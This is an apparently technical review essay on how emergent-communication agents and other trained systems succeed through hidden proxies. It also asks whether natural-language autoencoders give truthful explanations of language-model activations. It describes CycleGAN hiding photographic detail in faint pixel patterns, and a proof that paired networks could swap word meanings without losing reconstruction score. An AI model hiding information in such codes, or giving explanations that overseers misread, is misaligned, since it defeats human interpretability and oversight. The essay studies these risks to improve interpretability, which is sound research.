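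If a sender sees only the target and sorts pictures into brightness bands, it will put all the noise images in the same band. The agents will then score at chance on noise, even though their protocol doesn't encode objects. The same is true of protocols based on overall colour or texture, since both are much the same across the noise images. A noise-image test is better at detecting codes that depend on particular pixels or small patches, which vary from one noise image to the next.

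Dessì and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that a chance score on noise was "not sufficient to conclude" that the symbols had meanings people would recognise.

### The informed sender in a larger game

One result in the same study casts doubt on the idea that success on noise is a fixed property of the 2018 agents. In the appendix to *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, Dessì and colleagues retrained the informed sender, the design Bouchacourt and Baroni had used, in their own larger game.

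Without augmentation, the agents found the target among 128 candidates 31.2% of the time for familiar categories and 30.9% for new ones, but scored only 0.8% on noise, which is chance. Much had changed since 2018:

| | 2018 same-image game | 2021 re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained visual network | VGG | ResNet-50 |
| Training photographs | About 46,300, of 463 concepts | 1.3 million, in 1,000 categories |
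| Candidates | 2, always of different concepts | 128, drawn at random |
| Vocabulary | 100 symbols | 2,048 symbols |
| Training method | REINFORCE | Gumbel-Softmax |
| Noise | Vectors in place of VGG's output | Images made of random pixels |
| Success on photographs | 100% | 31% |
| Success on noise | 95% (chance 50%) | 0.8% (chance 0.8%) |

Failure to learn a good protocol may not fully explain why the informed sender and its receiver did poorly on noise. The agents with separate networks and no augmentation kept almost half of their success when noise replaced photographs. If the informed sender and its receiver had done the same, they would have scored about 15%.

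The number of candidates may also have changed what the agents learned. With two candidates, a message that means "higher" or "lower" always identifies the target, but with 128 it only halves the list, which gives a success rate of 1.6%. A more elaborate comparison could still work if each symbol meant "pick the candidate with the largest value" for a different weighted sum. With 2,048 independent sums, the target would have the largest value on at least one of them in virtually every round. This code needs no concepts and would work on noise vectors, but it must be much harder to learn than a two-symbol comparison.

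Scores from games with 2 and 128 candidates are also hard to compare. In another experiment in the appendix, agents trained with a single distractor picked the right picture from new categories 87.2% of the time with two candidates and 7.4% with 128. The 2018 different-image agents scored 87% on noise with two candidates, so a protocol of similar quality might score only a few per cent with 128, though that would still be well above 0.8%.

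The change in the noise is probably the best explanation. The 2018 noise vectors bypassed VGG, whereas the 2021 noise images went through a network that had learned to classify photographs. If that network gave all the noise images similar vectors, the agents had almost nothing to tell them apart by. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues' agents beat chance on noise images with a frozen pretrained network, so pretraining doesn't always remove the differences between them. Giving noise vectors directly to the re-tested agents would be a simple way to check.

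Augmentation had stopped the main agents from communicating about noise, but it unexpectedly raised the informed sender's score on noise from 0.8% to 3.6%, while success on photographs fell to 27.7%. If this test used the same 49,152 noise images as the main experiment, 3.6% is about 1,770 correct choices, compared with 384 expected from guessing. That difference is far too large to be luck in the test, though another training run might have turned out differently.

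Without augmentation, the informed sender scored at chance on the noise test. Dessì and colleagues took this as a sign that its poor results weren't due to a low-level code. The score is only weak evidence for that, because agents can fail on noise for other reasons. The researchers left the relation between the sender's design and success on noise to future work.

### How the diagnostics compare

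Other diagnostics miss different things, so they sometimes give conflicting results for the same agents. "Altered views" here includes different photographs of the same concept, and "attention maps" includes Grad-CAM, which Verma used.

| Diagnostic | What it detects | What it misses | A case of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise test | A protocol that works without objects | Object information in a protocol that also works on noise; brightness or texture codes that fail on noise | Dessì and colleagues' agents with separate networks and no augmentation scored 43% on noise, but their symbols matched categories better than chance |
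| RSA | Whether an agent groups pictures as the input or its partner does | Which part of the representation affects the message | With an RSA penalty, Kouwenhoven and colleagues' agents stayed close to the input but still beat chance on noise |
| Symbol and category agreement | Whether pictures with the same symbol tend to have the same label | Meanings that match no label; proxies that correlate with labels | The agents in the first row had above-chance agreement, but scored only 1.9% on altered photographs |
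| Abstractness | Whether a message leaves out what distinguishes one picture from others of its category | Features of the category that the message also leaves out | Bernard and colleagues' agents with a direct signal scored 0.99, but classifiers recovered shape from their messages only 64% of the time |
| Altered views | Whether a message still works when details of the picture change | Low-level features that survive the change | The 2018 different-image agents scored 83% on different photographs, but 87% on noise |
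| Attention maps | Where in the picture the network's output depends on | Which property of that region matters | Verma's agents succeeded at the game, but often relied on regions unrelated to the objects |

Some of these disagreements arise because the diagnostics apply to different stages of the game. RSA compares the agents' internal representations, while the noise test measures whether the receiver chooses correctly.

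Symbol agreement and abstractness both require labels based on categories chosen in advance. The noise test, RSA and augmented views don't need labels, so they are easier to use on large collections of photographs, but they provide less information about meaning.

A noise score can also serve as a baseline for other tests. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' agents did about as well on noise, which contains no scene, as on the Winoground image pairs. The agents may therefore not have needed any grasp of the scenes to score above chance on Winoground. Without the noise score, that result might look like evidence that they partly understood the scenes.

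The evidence that agents are not communicating about object concepts is strongest when several diagnostics agree. The agents that Dessì and colleagues trained with a shared network and no augmentation succeeded on noise and failed on altered photographs. Their symbols had no significant relation to the categories, and their visual network contained little accessible information about objects. Any one of these results might have an explanation compatible with object concepts, but it is hard to think of one that covers all four.

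### Changing one feature at a time

Even when all the diagnostics indicate that a protocol relies on a proxy, they don't show which one, because features of photographs tend to occur together. If a sender uses symbol 37 for dogs on snow, the symbol could mean "dog", "bright", "white background" or "dark patch in the middle", and collecting more photographs of dogs on snow won't show which meaning is right. To find out, researchers need to change one feature while keeping the others fixed.

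Suppose they edit only the sender's picture, and leave any distractor the sender sees unchanged. Three possible meanings of symbol 37 would lead to different results:

| Change to the picture | If 37 means "dog" | If 37 means "bright" | If 37 is a hash code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the snow and keep the dog | Symbol stays the same | Symbol changes | Symbol probably changes |
| Replace the dog with a cat of the same size and colour | Symbol changes | Symbol stays the same | Symbol probably changes |
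| Move the dog slightly to the left | Symbol stays the same | Symbol stays the same | Symbol may change |

The receiver needs a separate test because it may ignore part of the message or interpret it differently from the sender. Researchers would keep the message fixed and edit the candidate pictures to see which change makes the receiver choose a different one.

Mahaut and colleagues came closest to this with photographs when they recoloured, resized or blurred them, one change at a time. They used training pictures on which the receivers had made no errors, and the agents had never seen such changes before. The agents' sensitivity to blurring may also explain why agents with different visual networks found the target only 25.8% of the time on another dataset, CIFAR-100. Its photographs usually show a single object, as ImageNet's do, but they are small and low-resolution.

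The researchers made the same change to both agents' pictures, so the sender and receiver could still coordinate on any property of the edited versions. The small drop for greyscale pictures shows that the agents could manage without colour, but they may still have used it when it was available. Changing only the sender's picture would better test what the message normally conveys.

These edits also change the whole picture, so they can't separate the effect of an object from that of its background. This distinction matters for the sparse autoencoder feature for black dogs on white backgrounds. Mahaut and colleagues found that, among celebrity photographs, the same feature tended to pick out dark backgrounds or people with dark skin, and in one case make-up depicting an animal. They suggest that such features may combine simpler properties, such as foreground and background colours. Recolouring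 the dogs white and the backgrounds black would help show whether the feature depends on dogs or on a dark shape against a light background.

Researchers can also build the controlled difference into the game. *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* (2020) adapts SQOOP, a dataset made for answering questions about pictures of scattered characters. The target preserves every spatial relation between the characters in the sender's picture, while each distractor breaks at least one. The distractors look very similar to the target, which makes it harder for the agents to rely on low-level features. Success would be good evidence that the messages convey spatial relations, though a network might track the positions of dark patches without recognising any characters.

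Changing the message reveals how a code is organised. Bernard and colleagues measured "scrambling resistance", a score for how well agents cope when the symbols in a message are out of order. Agents with a direct signal about categories scored 82%, and those with an indirect signal scored 95%. The meaning of a symbol therefore seems to have depended little on its position.

### Extracting rules from messages

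Editing pictures requires some idea of which features to edit. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) describes an algorithm that can suggest candidates by searching for regular patterns in the sender's messages. The algorithm needs a list of attributes for every picture.

A made-up example with four pictures shows how ASRD works:

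| Picture | Message |
|---|---|
| Filled circle | 5-2-9 |
| Filled square | 5-2-4 |
| Empty circle | 5-8-9 |
| Empty square | 5-8-1 |

ASRD first groups the messages by one attribute, such as whether the shape is filled. It then looks for positions where every message in a group has the same symbol. Both messages for filled shapes have 5 in the first position and 2 in the second, while those for empty shapes have 5 and 8. If several positions vary together, ASRD treats them as one combined pattern. Finally, it discards positions that never change, which removes the 5 and leaves the rule that 2 in the second position goes with filled shapes and 8 with empty ones.

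Grouping messages by shape gives a rule for circles, whose messages always have 9 in third place, but not for squares, whose messages end in 4 or 1. The algorithm requires every message in a group to share the symbol, so it can miss a regularity that has only a few exceptions.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues trained populations of ten senders and ten receivers, first on drawings of two shapes. Each shape was an outlined or filled square, an outlined or filled circle, or a cross, and the two could have any of four spatial relations, giving 100 combinations. The agents trained on 80 combinations and were tested on the other 20. For the analysis, the researchers generated 100 pictures of each combination and ignored any message that made up less than 15% of the messages for that combination.

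They also varied how the visual network passed its features to the rest of the agent. Average pooling takes the mean of each feature over the whole picture, while flattening keeps a separate value for each location. A third version flattened the features and set the starting weights of the next layer so that each feature fed into its own neuron.

| Features | Success | Rules per sender |
|---|---|---|
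| Average pooling | 23.5% | 6 |
| Flattening | 36.0% | 8 |
| Flattening with special starting weights | 27.4% | 10 |

With average pooling, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. In the other three, the agents used 10-10-10 for two different filled shapes, without indicating which was the square and which was the circle. No pattern conveyed the spatial relation between the shapes. Average pooling is a likely reason, since it discards much of the information about where things are. The success rate alone wouldn't have shown that the messages lacked this spatial information.

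The second dataset contained photographs of people, animals and circular objects, cropped from larger pictures. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. ASRD found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. In one sender's messages, a long combination of symbols went with skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues describe this language as holistic, meaning a whole message stands for a single concept and its parts have no meanings of their own.

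A hash code would also produce high success with almost no topographic similarity. The rule for skateboarding shows some regularity, but photographs of skateboarders may share poses and concrete backgrounds too. The researchers acknowledge that ASRD may have difficulty finding meaningful patterns in holistic languages and doesn't always identify the value of an attribute that another attribute already determines. They also say its usefulness depends on how well structured the data are.

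ASRD's main limitation for finding proxies is that it can only express rules in terms of the attributes on its list. A filled shape covers more of the picture than an outline, so a sender that signalled the total amount of ink would appear to have a rule for filled shapes. Drawing some outlines thick enough to contain as much ink as the filled shapes would show which the sender was signalling.

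## When success hides proxies in other trained systems

Image classifiers can also succeed by using features their designers didn't intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that classify cows correctly on grass but not on a beach, because they had learned to use grass as evidence of a cow. Another network detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from familiar hospitals but not in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

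Geirhos and colleagues define *shortcuts* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. Their simplest example is a network trained to separate pictures of stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location or number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and any of these rules would have passed a test on similar pictures. It learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes.

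### How a shared code differs from a classifier's shortcut

People fix a classifier's labels in advance, so a shortcut has to correlate with them. A classifier can use grass to identify cows only while cows tend to stand on grass. In a referential game, nobody fixes what the symbols mean and the sender and receiver adapt to each other, so they can use any property that both can compute, even one unrelated to objects. In Dessì and colleagues' study, for example, the most successful agents used symbols with no significant relation to ImageNet's categories.

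This makes a shared code harder to detect. Researchers usually expose a shortcut by testing a model on images that break the correlation, such as a cow on a beach, and checking whether its score falls. A shared code may pass this test because both agents can still compute the same property from unfamiliar inputs, as the 2018 agents did with noise. Classifiers sometimes behave similarly. Geirhos and colleagues show an abstract pattern that standard networks label "guitar" with high certainty, and they call this kind of behaviour generalisation in an unintended direction.

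They also argue that a good test on unfamiliar data needs a well-defined intended solution, which white noise lacks. A classifier has no correct label to give a noise image. A referential game played on noise still has a correct answer, since one of the inputs is the target, but no message is right if the designer wanted the agents to name objects. The noise test therefore can't measure how close a protocol is to the intended one.

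### Matching two crops of one picture

Networks trained with SimCLR, the label-free method that resembles a referential game, can also learn shortcuts. Chen and colleagues recoloured each crop of a photograph so that a network couldn't match crops by colour alone.

Recolouring doesn't guarantee that the network will match crops by the property people care about. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for *Clever Hans effects*, in which a system is right for the wrong reasons. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around it. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

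Their method, BiLRP, divides a network's similarity score for two pictures among pairs of features, one from each picture. For instance, if two photographs of people with fish have a similarity of 0.8, 0.6 might come from matching the people and only 0.1 from matching the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to photographs from ImageNet's 16 fish classes. In the examples they show, SimCLR and the related method Barlow Twins rated photographs as similar because of the people in them, and hardly responded to the fish. The researchers attribute this to cropping, because a person in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both crops, which is enough to match the two crops.

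They then trained simple classifiers on the networks' features to identify the kind of fish. When they kept only test photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. A network trained on labels was generally more stable. Both drops were modest, and accuracy stayed far above the 6% or so expected from guessing among 16 classes, so the features still contained a good deal of information about the fish, even where people dominated the similarity score.

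The proxy depends on the training task. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, rated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a text logo in the corner, whereas SimCLR and Barlow Twins used the truck itself. A proxy can therefore be a recognisable but wrong thing, such as a person or a logo, rather than a low-level feature like average brightness.

### Photographic detail in a plain map

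CycleGAN, a system that translates between two kinds of picture, is closer to a pair of communicating agents. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, *F*, turns a photograph *x* into a map, and a second network, *G*, turns the map back into a photograph. Training rewards maps that look real and penalises the round-trip error

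‖*G*(*F*(*x*)) − *x*‖

The roads and buildings in the map are meant to carry the information needed to rebuild the photograph. But a map doesn't record the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so many photographs fit the same map. *G* could not reliably reproduce these details from a map with no hidden information.

Chu and colleagues found that *G* was using information hidden in the map. In one case it reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof, although the roof looked plain grey in the map. When they increased the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in the grey area.

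Suppose, for example, that the grey area has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. *F* can write 201 wherever the roof has a dot and leave the rest at 200. A person sees plain grey, but *G* can learn to turn each 201 into a dot.

To find out where the information was, the researchers added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only about three brightness levels changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise, and JPEG compression destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changes neighbouring pixels together, had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern, not in the parts of the map that people read.

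Both networks had adapted to this code. Chu and colleagues calculated how much they had to change a map to make *G* produce a photograph of their choice, and this change became smaller during training. *G* was becoming more sensitive to faint patterns while *F* was learning to produce them, whereas a classifier's labels can't adapt to a shortcut in this way.

People could read CycleGAN's maps, unlike the symbols in the 2018 experiment. The round-trip error depends on both the visible map and the faint pattern, so you can't tell from a low error how much a person could learn from the map.

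### Describing a language model's activity in English

*Natural language autoencoders* use English text in place of the map. They describe an *activation*, a long list of numbers that a language model computes partway through processing a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* and writes a short explanation *z*. The *reconstructor* sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the squared error

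‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always giving the average activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the explanation to be readable or true. They encourage readability in two other ways. Before the main training, both networks learn from English summaries of the text that produced each activation, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. During the main training, the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8, and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from its earlier way of writing.

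The explanations have helped researchers find faulty training examples. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had inferred that the user really spoke that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

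Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes like CycleGAN's. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information didn't depend on exact wording. This is good evidence against a code in the choice of synonyms or the order of points.

But many specific claims in the explanations were false. For example, an explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a particular source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details. On average, removing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the score was somewhat related to truth. But the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

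### What happens if two words change places

Denamganaï proves that consistently replacing messages can leave every reconstruction score unchanged. Suppose two activations are equally common, (1, 0) when the user is writing in French and (0, 1) when the user is writing in Spanish. One autoencoder describes these activations with two words, used normally. A second swaps the words, and its reconstructor reverses the swap.

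| Activation | Normal explanation | Swapped explanation | Reconstruction by either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), French | "French" | "Spanish" | (0.9, 0.1) |
| (0, 1), Spanish | "Spanish" | "French" | (0.1, 0.9) |

The squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 in every case. Always predicting the average activation, (0.5, 0.5), would give a squared error of 0.5, so both pairs explain 1 − 0.02/0.5 = 96% of the variance. But someone who takes the words literally is always right about the first pair and always wrong about the second.

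The general proof is just as short. Let *V* be the verbaliser and let σ be any rule that replaces each text with a different one and can be reversed. The new verbaliser writes σ(*V*(*h*)), and the new reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before doing its usual work. The two changes cancel:

*R*(σ⁻¹(σ(*V*(*h*)))) = *R*(*V*(*h*))

No score that depends only on the final reconstruction, however high, can therefore guarantee that people will understand the explanations correctly.

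Paraphrasing might not reveal the swap either. If "the user writes in Spanish" becomes "this person is writing Spanish", the swapped reconstructor can still turn "Spanish" back into "French". The paraphrase test can find information in the wording, but it can't show that the claims are true.

The proof doesn't imply that training will produce such swaps, and starting from ordinary English summaries makes a wholesale swap unlikely. An experiment by Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, gives a better idea of what training allows. They first trained one autoencoder on implausible explanations, such as a claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. Denamganaï reports that it eventually explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a standard version. Reconstruction training did little to correct the bad start, as a language model judged only 0.7% of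 the autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

### Testing explanations against close alternatives

Denamganaï then tested how much the explanations reveal, using released autoencoders for two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of 96 real conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. For example, it changed a "reality-shifting adventure" to a "time-traveling adventure".

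A judge, also a language model, read only the explanation and had to pick the true account from up to eight rivals. In an easier version of the test, the rival accounts described different conversations, so the judge only had to identify the right conversation.

The basic score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, with ties counting as half. But edited sentences can look slightly odd, which may give the answer away. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with an explanation from an unrelated conversation, to find out how well the judge could do without relevant evidence. The final measure is

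gain = (score − score with unrelated evidence)/(1 − score with unrelated evidence)

For Qwen's explanations, the judge scored 0.615 with the right explanation and 0.563 with an unrelated one. The gain was 12% of the possible improvement from 0.563 to a perfect score of 1 (0.052/0.437).

The table shows the gains for Qwen. The reconstructor can also act as a judge by converting the explanation and each account into activations and measuring their similarity. The linear probe is a simple model that works directly from the activation. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account so a judge can't succeed by recognising the original wording.

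| Judge and evidence | Right conversation | True account | True account, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, full conversation | 95% | 100% | 92% |
| Language model, explanation | 73% | 12% | 13% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, explanation | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, explanation | 64% | 18% | 7% |
| Linear probe, activation | 74% | 17% | 5% |

The explanations were good enough to identify the conversation but contained little that distinguished a true account from a similar false one. After paraphrasing, only the language model's gains were statistically significant. The model did better with Gemma's explanations, gaining about 25% with either wording, but it gained far more from the full conversation. Scores for the full conversation were near-perfect partly because Denamganaï had already removed false accounts that another judge failed to reject after reading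 it.

In the image games, similar distractors gave the sender a reason to include details. The autoencoder's objective has no distractors, so it doesn't directly reward explanations that rule out similar but false ones.

### Why a private code doesn't explain the failure

Qwen's reconstructor gained no more from Qwen's explanations than Gemma's reconstructor did, although it should have if Qwen's verbaliser and reconstructor had developed private meanings. Gemma's reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more from Gemma's explanations than Qwen's reconstructor did, which suggests that Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor shared some conventions. However, Gemma's reconstructor did worse than Qwen's with paraphrased accounts, and Denamganaï couldn't explain why. Neither autoencoder separated true accounts from false ones well with either reconstructor.

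This comparison would miss a consistent swap like the one between "French" and "Spanish". The accounts are in ordinary English, so the swapped pair's own reconstructor would misread them just as an outsider would, matching an explanation that says "Spanish" with the false account that says "Spanish". But such a swap should lower the scores below those for unrelated evidence, and Qwen's were slightly above them. The language model's success at identifying conversations is also hard to reconcile with a wholesale change in the meanings of words.

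Another method had the same difficulty, even though it had no partner to develop a code with. An *Activation Oracle* is a language model that answers questions about activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. Denamganaï asked one to describe Gemma's activations. The judge gained 19% on the close alternatives with the oracle's descriptions, compared with 26% with the autoencoder's explanations.

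A simpler explanation is that the verbaliser leaves details out. Denamganaï conjectures that changing one claim in an account may barely affect the reconstructed activation, so training does little to correct errors in that claim. Some details may also be hard to recover from a single activation, as the linear probe's low scores suggest.

In a second experiment, the activation did contain the missing information. The two language models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion. The hint sometimes changed a model's answer and sometimes matched the answer it would have given anyway. Denamganaï could tell these cases apart by running the same question without the hint.

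Just before the model answered, a linear probe on the activation could partly distinguish cases in which the hint had changed the answer from cases in which it hadn't. On one set of questions, it ranked a case of the first kind above one of the second 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma, where chance is 50%. But none of the explanations at that point, 465 for Qwen and 630 for Gemma, mentioned the hint. Judges that read the explanations gained at most 8%. Lazaridou and colleagues' agents had shown a similar gap in 2018. The sender's visual network contained an object's position, although its messages didn't need to convey that position.

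CycleGAN's maps contained details that people couldn't see, whereas these explanations seem mostly to have lacked the details that the judges needed, so learning to decode them would not help much. Denamganaï proposes adding a training objective that rewards explanations that separate true accounts from close false ones. That would encourage the verbaliser to include such details, but the judge in this objective would probably have to be a model that isn't trained alongside the verbaliser. Otherwise the two could still learn meanings that only they share.
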